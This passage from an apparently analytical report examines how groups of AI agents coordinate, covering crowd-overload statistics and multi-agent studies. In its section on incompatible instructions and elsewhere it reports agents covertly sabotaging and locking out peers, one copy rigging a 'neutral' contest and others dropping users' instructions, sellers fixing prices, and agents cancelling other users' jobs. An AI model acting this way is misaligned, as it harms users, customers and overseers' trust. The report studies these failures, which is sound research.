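The sum in brackets is 7 when seven agents all choose independently. It is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19 when they form blocs of 3, 3 and 1, and 49 when they form a single herd. *Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market* uses the same reasoning to show that the variance is about N/4 when N agents toss fair coins independently and about N²/4 when they act as one crowd.

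The figure of 19 holds only if the blocs choose independently. Hart, Jefferies and Johnson point out in *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game* that a crowd and a second crowd that does the opposite largely cancel out, leaving only the difference in their sizes. If the two blocs of three always make opposite choices, exactly one bloc requests the resource in every round, and the seventh agent sometimes does too. The total is then always 3 or 4 requests, which never exceeds a capacity of 4 and always exceeds a capacity of 2. Johnson places the crossover at the point where the requests from such opposing blocs first fit within the capacity.

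But a larger variance doesn't always mean more overload. The table gives the calculated share of rounds in which seven agents would overload the system. In the first column of results, each agent requests with probability C/N, where N is the number of agents. In the other columns, each agent or bloc requests with probability 1/2.

| Capacity | Independent, probability C/N | Independent, fair coin | Blocs of 3, 3 and 1, fair coin | One herd of 7, fair coin |
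|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% | 25% | 50% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% | 13% | 50% |

Agents that toss fair coins together make an average of 3.5 requests per round. Grouping makes rounds with unusually few or unusually many requests more common. At a capacity of 1, this reduces overload, because the system avoids overload only when there are unusually few requests. At a capacity of 6, it increases overload, because only an unusually high number of requests exceeds capacity. This fits Johnson's finding that tribes reduced overload when the resource was scarce and slightly increased it when the resource was plentiful. Variety among the models made overload worse under scarcity, although variety keeps Arthur's bar working, possibly because agents that differ more are less likely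 to all stay away in the same round.

### What the simplest agents know

Johnson's simplest agents request with probability C/N, so their average number of requests equals the capacity. With seven agents and a capacity of 2, each requests with probability 2/7, and the chance of at most two requests is

(5/7)⁷ + 7 × (2/7) × (5/7)⁶ + 21 × (2/7)² × (5/7)⁵ ≈ 0.68

The simplest agents, which each try to use the resource with probability 2/7, overload the system in about 32% of rounds. But that probability is based on the system's capacity, which the more sophisticated agents aren't told. If the simplest agents didn't have that information either and tossed fair coins, they would overload the system in 77% of rounds.

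In the table's first two columns of results, agents that toss fair coins overload the resource more often than agents that request with probability C/N at capacities of 1 to 3, and less often at 4 to 6. The crossover is at half the population, as in Johnson's experiment, even though both groups of agents choose at random. At a capacity of 1, the coin-tossers' overload rate is 94%, close to the 92% in the experiment. Johnson's main result may therefore depend largely on which agents had information about the capacity.

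The sophisticated agents could in principle learn the capacity from experience. In the earlier simulations of *Minority game with arbitrary cutoffs*, Johnson, Hui and colleagues told 101 players only whether a bar had been too full, not its capacity. Average attendance still fell when they lowered the capacity. But with a capacity of 30, the bar was permanently too full in some runs. By chance, about a quarter of the players held two strategies that both sent them to the bar after a series of crowded nights. When more than 30 players did, they kept the bar too full because they had no other strategy to switch to.

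Two comparisons would avoid the problem. One is between the higher levels, where none of the agents know the capacity. Johnson found that at those levels, under scarcity, learning made overload worse while tribes reduced it. The other would require a new experiment in which every agent knows the capacity.

The rate of overload also ignores unused capacity, so agents that never request anything would score perfectly. Johnson and colleagues note that a game with N agents and capacity L mirrors one with capacity N − L if requesting and not requesting are swapped. Seven agents that decide by tossing fair coins overload a capacity of 1 in 94% of rounds, and they leave at least one unit unused equally often when the capacity is 6. In that second case they waste 2.5 units on average, compared with about 0.3 for agents that request with probability 6/7. The near-zero overload that Johnson reports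 for plentiful resources may involve similar waste. A power grid operator might accept that, but someone paying for idle servers might not.

When the resource is scarce, the overload rate can rank the worst group above a better one. At a capacity of 1, the herd of seven overloads the resource less often than the independent coin-tossers, but none of its agents ever gets a unit, because either all seven request one or none do.

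### Large commercial models

All seven of Johnson's models were small, so the claim that larger models do worse rests on a companion study. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports 43 games of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and a capacity of 1 or 2. The small models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the large ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt gave each agent the number of players and the capacity, and instructed it to make the winning choice as often as possible. It usually also gave the agent a personality, such as optimistic or cautious.

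With four agents and a capacity of 2, groups of large models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and groups of small models in 53.8%. Agents that request with probability C/N, which is one half here, would overload it in 31.25%. This comparison is fairer than the one in Johnson's experiment because the models knew the capacity. Agents that tossed fair coins without knowing the capacity would have the same 31.25% overload rate.

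The difference between large and small models is less certain. Mori and Johnson warn that the two sets of games may have differed in the agents' personalities and in how randomness was added to their choices. Personality had a strong effect. In games with three large models and a capacity of 1, cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%. This range is 64 points, while the gap between large and small models is 19, so a few more optimists among the large models could have produced much of that gap. The study gives no margin of error for the large or small models' rates.

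Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Mori and Johnson sorted the agents by behaviour and put 19 of the 20 from the four-agent games with large models in a single category. Members of that category requested during an overload in only 20.6% of rounds on average. But at least three of four agents must request to overload a capacity of 2, so if the 72.5% overload rate describes the same games, the average agent requested during an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Twenty agents in groups of four also amount to only five games.

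The scoring rule accounts for part of the overload. An agent gains a point if it requests when there is room or stays away when there is an overload, and otherwise loses one. If the other three agents decide by tossing fair coins, an agent that requests gains the point half the time, when at most one of the others also requests. An agent that stays away gains it only one time in eight, when all three others request. A self-interested agent should therefore request more than half the time. The two choices become equally good when every agent requests about 65% of the time, and the system then overloads in about 57% of rounds.

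The small models were instructed to be self-interested, and their 53.8% was close to the equilibrium for competent self-interested players. Their result therefore reflects the rule more than any failure to reason. The large models did clearly worse than this equilibrium, so their 72.5%, if correct, needs another explanation. Mori and Johnson suggest that larger models find patterns in the recent history that aren't there and then act on the same pattern together.

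### Can copies learn to act differently?

Results from more recent models weaken the claim that capability is the problem. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of one model play single-round games without communicating, and told each copy that the others ran the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint result to +1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium in which all the players behave alike.

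The hardest game for two copies of a model was one in which both gain by choosing different actions. Several small open models scored below −0.5 because both copies tended to choose the same action. Among the open models, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters, size did not predict success. Two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, came close to the best result. The experiment labelled the copies Player 1 and Player 2, so a capable model could have used the numbers to decide who took which action. Developers could easily add such labels in real deployments.

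Agents did worse in larger groups. Sinishaw and colleagues tested eleven open models in games with four to six agents, where everyone loses as more agents crowd onto one resource. With two actions to choose from, DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 0.51 and Gemma 4 e4B 0.49, but eight of the models scored below 0. With three actions, even the two best models fell slightly below 0. The frontier models were left out of these games because of the cost, so their success in pairs may not extend to groups.

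More reasoning can also make a model too confident that others think as it does. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested models with unfamiliar partners in games that reward cooperation rather than avoiding a crowd. Two smaller models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, did worse at higher reasoning effort because they were more likely to invent a convention and assume their partner would follow it.

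Copies may find it easier to act differently if they can remember and talk. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) adapted Arthur's bar by placing 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid with a bar that became uncomfortable once 12 were inside. The copies started without memories and could send messages to others nearby. The prompt set no task and did not mention the limit, and a copy learned whether the bar was crowded only by going in.

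In all ten runs, the number inside settled slightly above 12, which left the bar slightly too full. The copies did not all act alike, although they ran the same model. Those inside chose to stay in 76.5% of steps when the bar was comfortable, but in only 42.4% when it was crowded. Copies that had been inside longer before it became crowded were more likely to remain, so their different histories helped determine who left. The experiment tested only one version of one model, so it can't show whether further tuning would have made the crowding better or worse.

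## Groups made of successive Claude models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave several successive ones the same group tasks and published the results in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026). Anthropic tested two older models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and four later ones (Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5), though not every model took part in every experiment.

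Each group consisted of copies of a single Claude model. The models are separate products, not checkpoints from one training run, and Anthropic may have trained the newer ones to work with other agents. The experiments can therefore show whether groups improved as the models did, but not what tuning on individual scores contributed. Anthropic also designed the tasks, ran them on its own products and chose which results to publish. Many of those results are unflattering, so it probably didn't pick them to make the models look good, but outside tests of the same models would be more convincing.

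### A game built by up to 80 agents

Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each group had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. To change the game, an agent opened a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the shared version. When two agents change the same lines differently, someone has to reconcile the changes before both can be merged.

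Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests each group merged and how much code the agents shared. An agent's code-sharing score is the proportion of the code in its files that other agents wrote, with more weight on the files it contributed to most. If it wrote 90 of the 100 lines in its only file, it scores 0.1.

| Model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large groups | Agents changed the same files |
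| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very little |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both groups closed few of them. The agents' changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The fraction of pull requests that were merged also fell steeply as these groups grew. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 80 form 3,160, so if every pair is equally likely to conflict, eight times as many agents produce about 70 times as many conflicts.

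Anthropic writes that Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts "by hardly working together at all", which may be too harsh. Programmers often split a project into separate files so that they don't have to edit the same ones, and an agent can use another agent's code without changing it.

Neither measure is a score for the finished game. The newer models made the project run more smoothly, but every model's games were bad, with baffling interfaces and a pace unsuited to human players. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference either.

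### Decisions that depend on unshared facts

Another experiment used a "hidden profile" task, which has a clear right answer and which psychologists use to study how groups pool information. Every member knows some facts that point to the wrong choice, and each also knows something the others don't. The members can identify the right choice only by combining their private facts, and nobody tells them that their information differs.

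*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose a place of safety. All four know that West City and East Town are ready to receive people and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth that a huge fire has stopped the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves North Hill, reached by its driveway.

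In Anthropic's version, four copies of a model discussed a decision with two options, such as whom to hire, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority of Mythos 5 copies chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for the other models. If four agents tossed coins, at least three would pick the better option 31% of the time, so discussion gave the other models little or no advantage over chance.

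A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, whichever model it was, but the models' group scores ranged from 17% to 85%. A developer who tested only single agents would therefore have seen almost no difference between Mythos 5 and the other models. However, the group score rose at the top of the range rather than falling.

Li and colleagues found a similar gap in 15 models from other developers. On 65 tasks, groups were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. Groups of Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, at 67%. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its copies would do together. Some versions of GPT-5, for example, did no better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini, although they reasoned better alone.

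Human groups have the same difficulty. In three of these tasks, discussion raised their accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, while people who had all the facts from the start reached 60.4%. A meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that human groups spend much more time on facts that all members know than on facts that only one member knows.

The agents' main problem was failing to mention their facts. Li and colleagues tested this on 18 tasks by having each GPT-4.1 agent disclose everything it knew in the first round, which raised accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6%. Accuracy reached 80% under a lighter protocol, which instructed each agent to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then weigh the evidence before voting. These gains were about as large as any difference between models, and neither change in procedure required tuning.

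Pooling facts also requires agents to believe one another. Anthropic tested this separately by giving one agent reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could detect the lies only by noticing contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept making the right decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

Anthropic points out that the two tests call for opposite corrections. A model that trusts others less will resist the liar but may also dismiss the one group member with the decisive fact. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so it must have been better than the other models at telling when to trust, rather than simply more trusting or more suspicious.

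### Agents with incompatible instructions

In the hidden-profile tasks, all the agents had the same goal. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which three copies of a model had instructions that they couldn't all carry out. Each copy had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The program ran on a machine they shared, and each copy started with no information about the others. The copies had four hours per run, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

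Copies of every model quickly mistook each other's work for deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged one another, sometimes covertly, and in many runs one copy shut the others out of the machine. Anthropic sorted the runs by whether the conflict ended by force, by all but one copy giving up, by a truce, or not at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

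In some Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 runs, one copy won by force before undoing the damage and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic observes that more skilled models can take forceful action sooner and are not necessarily better at coordinating. Mythos 5 groups did best on how the conflict ended, but they might rank lower on a measure of harm done before the truce.

A truce can also leave users with less than they wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the copies agreed to a speed contest between the three languages. One copy privately looked for a contest that would seem neutral but probably favour its own language. The losers accepted the result and dropped their users' instructions. In many other runs with a truce, the copies asked a human to decide, which at least gave the users a say.

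### How one error becomes many

The three copies fought because their instructions differed. Copies with the same instructions can also cause trouble, by doing the same thing at the same time. When Anthropic started 30 agents together in an early version of the game project, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) with the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title.

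The results were worse when the agents' actions affected one another. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. The agents could talk, yet they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs through a queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted only 117 jobs. An agent may get ahead by asking more often than the others, but it loses that advantage when they all do the same.

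Anthropic describes individual agents as "low variance", meaning that copies in the same situation tend to act alike. This makes their errors cluster, though not more common on average. Suppose that each of 30 agents has a 5% chance of making a certain mistake, and that the system they run can tolerate five such mistakes at once. If the agents err independently, more than five will err together only 0.3% of the time. If they all make the same choice, all 30 will err together 5% of the time, and the system will fail whenever they do.

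Testing one agent would show a 5% error rate in both cases. As with majority votes, tuning could lower that rate and still make the whole system less safe. If tuning reduced each agent's error rate to 2% but made independent agents identical, the chance of a system failure would rise from 0.3% to 2%.

Anthropic's evidence doesn't show that tuning has this effect. Anthropic presents these cases as examples and doesn't compare how alike the copies of older and newer models were. It also expects people would have varied more, but didn't run the same tasks with people. In real use, agents will often have different histories, instructions and developers, and Anthropic expects them to act less alike than its copies did.

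Acting alike can even benefit the group at the expense of others. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same goods, bought at the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they could talk privately, and matched one another's public prices to the penny even when they couldn't talk at all. The sellers earned more as a group, and the extra money would have come from their customers.

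### Convergence in a large team

Copies that talk can also become more alike as they work. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), teams of Qwen3.8-27B agents had 12 hours and a forum to improve solutions that a program could score. The agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes.

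Sharing of this kind helped teams of ten, but large teams settled on one approach. Wang and colleagues tested large teams on four tasks, and a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64 on all of them. The best result from ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 on each task, by 8 to 30%.

Their explanation is that separate teams give the best result more chances to be unusually good. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of N independent attempts is

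average + (standard deviation × a)

where a depends on N and is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On one machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula gives

100 single agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7

10 teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1

One team of 100 makes a single attempt, so its expected score is its average. That average would need to be above 92.1 to beat the ten small teams. Differences between attempts are therefore useful when someone can pick out the best one, and a group that converges early loses some of that benefit.

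The drop between 64 and 100 agents is less certain than the advantage of small teams, because Wang and colleagues ran large teams only one to five times per size. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index also listed only the newest and unread posts, so some of the loss may come from agents missing older posts rather than copying one another.

### A coordinated search for software flaws

In other work, groups of Claude agents have done well. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. The agents also built tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws and Opus 4.8 agents found 41.

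For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent Mythos Preview agents to particular parts of the code. The agents found 21 flaws, but they had much less computing time and less code to search.

| Mythos Preview | Coordinated group | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The coordinated group therefore found about three times as many flaws for the same amount of text, not thirteen times as many. Roughly half of its finds were outside the core code, where the independent agents were not allowed to look. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable when only flaws in the core code are counted. Halving the group's rate gives about 4.9 flaws per million tokens, still above the independent agents' 3.2, but "roughly half" is too imprecise to support a strong conclusion from that difference.

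Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, likewise conclude that the experiment does not show whether communication made the search more efficient. Much of the group's success may have come from its freedom to choose where to look, which independent agents could also have. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, which is a reason to use both methods when the goal is to find as many flaws as possible.

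These agents barely relied on one another, so if one missed a flaw, the others could still find theirs. The game project was harder because one agent's change could break another's.

### Teams that built on one another's work

Agents can also succeed when their work is closely connected. According to Futurum Group's *Truth or Dare*, 16 Opus 4.6 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. It had roughly 100,000 lines, cost about $20,000 and could compile a working version of the Linux operating system's core. Agents running the same model left most of their pull requests unmerged in the game project. The compiler agents probably did better partly because they could run tests to see whether a change had worked, while the game agents could not test whether their game was fun.

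The largest success so far is a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents turned a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof from 1995 into 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The agents took 11 days and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems, with only occasional guidance from a researcher.

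The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of what others had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved the project to Prove2Me, a platform that tracks which statements depend on which others. An agent could find a statement that was ready to prove, work on it in a separate file and leave the result for others to use. The agents so rarely had to edit the same file that they resembled the Opus 4.8 agents whose low code-sharing scores Anthropic had treated as a weakness.

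Copies also caught one another's errors. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the project, reports that other agents usually checked a new statement before anyone tried to prove it, which exposed several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's reasoning, and the second agent checked the point and dropped its plan. Low variance evidently doesn't mean all copies make the same mistakes, at least when they're working on different things. Lean rejected any invalid proof, so an error that all the agents shared could waste time but couldn't get an invalid proof accepted.

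This fits Park and colleagues' experiments with small teams, in which communication helped most when agents had enough computing time and could check whether a colleague's result was an improvement. Without such a check, a team may abandon a good solution for a worse one.

A team of agents running a newer model later reproduced the Fermat proof with less specialised support. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents, running an early version of Fable 5.2, that finished in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens as the first team, and their proof was one seventh as long. Instead of Prove2Me, they had a general-purpose database and an ordinary code repository. One agent led the team and assigned work to the other 999, and no researcher directed them.

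The better model probably helped, but the second team also had other advantages. Anthropic gave it a list of 60 statements to prove, which set out the steps to follow, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. It also gave each agent a separate virtual machine, because more than half of its earlier runs with 100 agents on one machine had run out of memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart. To separate the effect of the model from these advantages, Anthropic would have to give an older model the same statements, lemmas and machines.

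## Teams of agents compared with a single agent

The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had thousands of separate statements to divide among themselves. But many jobs are small enough for one agent, so the user has to decide whether adding agents will help or cause a team shortfall, meaning a worse result than one agent of the same kind would get alone. For this report, a shortfall matters mainly if it grows as the agents improve.

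### One agent for everyone or one agent each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two ways of serving several people who share something scarce. Either a single agent, the coordinator, handled everyone's requests, or each person had their own agent and the agents could exchange messages. The study used up to five models in 77 scenarios, spread over four environments:

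- Compute budget. Between 4 and 16 researchers have jobs to run overnight on a shared budget of tokens. In one scenario, four researchers' 92 jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. The score is the value of the finished jobs, as a share of the best possible plan.
- Merge queue. Four programmers each want a fix merged before a release, but there are too few test machines to check every fix in time.
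- Clinic. Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. An agent succeeds if it books its patient in time and finds a new slot for the routine patient it displaced.
- Group order. Up to 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them makes a particular request, such as having only a side dish. The score is how often the final order honours it.

| | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
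|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders, the coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did.

The shortfall is large, especially on the compute budget, where both teams scored less than half of what their coordinators scored alone. The stronger model still made the better team there. Opus 5 teams scored two and a half times as much as Sonnet 5 teams, and about as much as a single Sonnet 5 coordinator. Opus 5 had the larger shortfall in points, 34 compared with 20 for Sonnet 5, but the smaller one as a percentage, since its team kept 47% of its coordinator's score and the Sonnet 5 team kept only 38%. API errors removed three of the 25 compute-budget scenarios for Opus 5, so the two sets of runs don't match exactly.

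An exception occurred in the clinic when patients gave all the relevant facts in one call. Opus 5 teams succeeded 71.1% of the time, compared with 85.2% for Sonnet 5 teams. The Opus 5 coordinator also did worse than the Sonnet 5 coordinator, but by a smaller margin. When Opus 5 agents failed, they had usually booked the patient on a later day instead of displacing a routine appointment.

### Why the teams fell behind

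The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more agents, because the coordinator had other advantages besides working alone. It saw every request in one context (the text a model can draw on at a given moment), while each team member started with only its own user's request. The coordinator also served all the users, while each team member served one and the team had no common goal.

The clinic results partly isolate the effect of scattered information. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol teams succeeded 56.9% of the time and the coordinator 92.6%. When the facts arrived in one call, the teams succeeded 92.8% of the time and the coordinator 96.8%. With one call, the gap between teams and the coordinator was 4 points or less for three of the five models, but it was still 12 points for Opus 5. Even when the facts arrived over several calls, the Opus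 5 agent handling the booking had all of them in 57% of the cases where the team failed.

A message channel didn't always help teams either. In the clinic, teams without one did as well as or better than teams with one for four of the five models, and Opus 5 teams did 11.5 points better without it. Agents without the channel could still leave notes on patients' records. On the compute budget, which had no such notes, teams without messages reached only 7% of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

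Participation also fell as teams grew. On the compute budget, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted dropped from 82% in teams of four (about three agents) to 25% in teams of sixteen (about four). For Sonnet 5, the share dropped from 66% to 10%, so the number of active agents also fell, from 2.6 to 1.6. The larger teams faced different scenarios, which may account for some of the decline.

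Some agents that did act interfered with the others. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank another user's jobs without agreement 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had a higher group score than runs of the same scenario without it. Tuning agents on that score might therefore reward behaviour that individual users would object to.

Group orders often went wrong because of timing. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the message entered its context before checkout in only 47 to 67% of runs. The agent honoured the request in 56 to 68% of runs where it had the message in time and in 19 to 36% of runs where it didn't.

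Cemri, Pan and colleagues had catalogued such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Working with expert annotators, they identified 14 types of failure from 150 records of agent teams, according to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026). The annotators' agreement was 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the full collection has 1,642 records from seven software frameworks, and the failures fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. An order placed before the agent had read its messages would belong in the second group. The clinic agents' preference for a later day looks more like the first, since changing the instructions largely corrected it.

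Cemri's team argues that better models alone won't remove all these failures, because a badly organised team can fail even if its members are sophisticated (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). That is plausible, but a catalogue of failures can't establish it. That would require running the same teams with weaker and stronger models and checking which failures remained.

### How far instructions and a team lead closed the gap

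Paliskara and colleagues tried several remedies on the Claude teams. On the compute budget, they added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, and told it to direct the others to create the most value. Teams with a lead did better than teams without one at every size. When the lead was also told to rank jobs by value, the team beat the coordinator with four and eight users, but not with sixteen. Adding a lead turns a group of equals into a hierarchy, so the improvement fits Anthropic's observation that agents have trouble mainly when they have to treat one another as peers.

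Having a lead mattered less in the merge queue. Teams reached 97% of the best possible value when the lead and all the agents knew the release manager's priorities and the lead dropped the last fix at the start. Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities did about as well without a lead.

In the clinic, the most effective remedy was to give every agent three instructions: to offer urgent patients only same-day visits, to act on information that came through another caller, and to book the visit before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. The coordinators had scored 84.3% and 74.2%, respectively.

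This shows that most of the team's shortfall came from a booking habit that a few sentences of instruction could change. The first set of figures alone would have made teamwork look much harder for these models than it was. The results don't show that a team is better than a coordinator, because the coordinators worked without the new instructions, and the rule about same-day visits would probably have helped them too.

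No remedy worked everywhere. In the group orders, letting only a lead agent check out did no better than rerunning the failed scenarios unchanged. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages helped. With that block, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded on a second try, compared with 46% without it. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62% and 30%.

### Why a better agent leaves less to gain

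A team can repair a single agent's mistakes, but only if there are mistakes to repair. It can also spoil work that the agent would have got right, for example by losing a fact in a message. Let p be the share of tasks that one agent gets right, r the share of its failures that a team repairs, and c the share of its successes that a team spoils. Then

team score = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)r

gain over one agent = (1 − p)r − pc

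A team's gain over a single agent shrinks as the single agent's success rate, p, rises. It becomes a loss once p exceeds r / (r + c), where r is the share of the single agent's failures that the team repairs and c is the share of its successes that the team spoils. In a hypothetical example, a team that repairs 30% of failures and spoils 10% of successes breaks even when the single agent succeeds 75% of the time.

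| One agent | Team | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 54% | +14 |
| 60% | 66% | +6 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 84% | −6 |

This is a ceiling effect. The team improves in every row, even though its advantage over the single agent turns into a shortfall. Tuning that raised the agent from 60% to 90% would raise the group score by 18 points. The group score would fall only if tuning also lowered r or raised c by enough to outweigh that gain.

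### A threshold at 45%

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, looked for this effect in 260 configurations of models, team designs and tasks. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, and gave each team the same total number of steps as a single agent. In one design, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without checking them. In the others, the agents took direction from a lead agent, discussed the task as equals, or did both. The table gives averages over the models, with changes relative to the single agent's score.

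| Task | One agent | Best team design | Change | Change with worst design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |

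Kim and colleagues estimate from a statistical model of these results that adding agents starts to hurt performance once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. The results in the table roughly fit this estimate, except for the office tasks. But the tasks also differ in how easily agents can divide them. In financial analysis, one agent can read the news while another reads company filings. In the Minecraft task, a single agent could look up a recipe, place the ingredients and craft the item in three steps. The team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to the crafting. With only six benchmarks, it's hard to separate the effect of a high single-agent score from the effect of a task that is hard to divide.

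The 45% figure is also imprecise. It comes from dividing one estimated coefficient (0.040) by another (0.236), and the 95% interval for the first runs from −0.074 to 0.155. That uncertainty alone gives the threshold a range of more than ten points. Chance could also produce part of the pattern. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so a single agent with a true success rate of 50% could easily score 65%, making a team look worse by comparison.

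Kim and colleagues' full statistical model accounts for about 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to. A much simpler one that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounts for 36%. The full model is more useful for choosing a design, since it identified the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a model based on ability alone.

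Models with higher general ability did better under all five arrangements, whether they worked alone or in teams. This may be the most relevant result for the question of tuning. It isn't a test of tuning, because the nine models are different products, but we would expect the opposite result if better agents generally made worse groups.

### Six team designs with the same model

If the same threshold held for every task, teams would help most where a single agent is weakest. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides a check by comparing six published team designs with a single agent on ten benchmarks. Every run used GPT-4.1 and was repeated three times on the same 3,302 problems.

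| | Accuracy | Tokens, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 76.7% | 1 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 |

EvoAgent, which rewrites its agents' prompts as it runs, was the only team to beat the single agent overall. The three weakest teams used less than half as many tokens as the single agent, so they may have done badly partly because they did less work. Doing less work does not explain why ChatEval and LLM-Debate also failed to beat the single agent overall.

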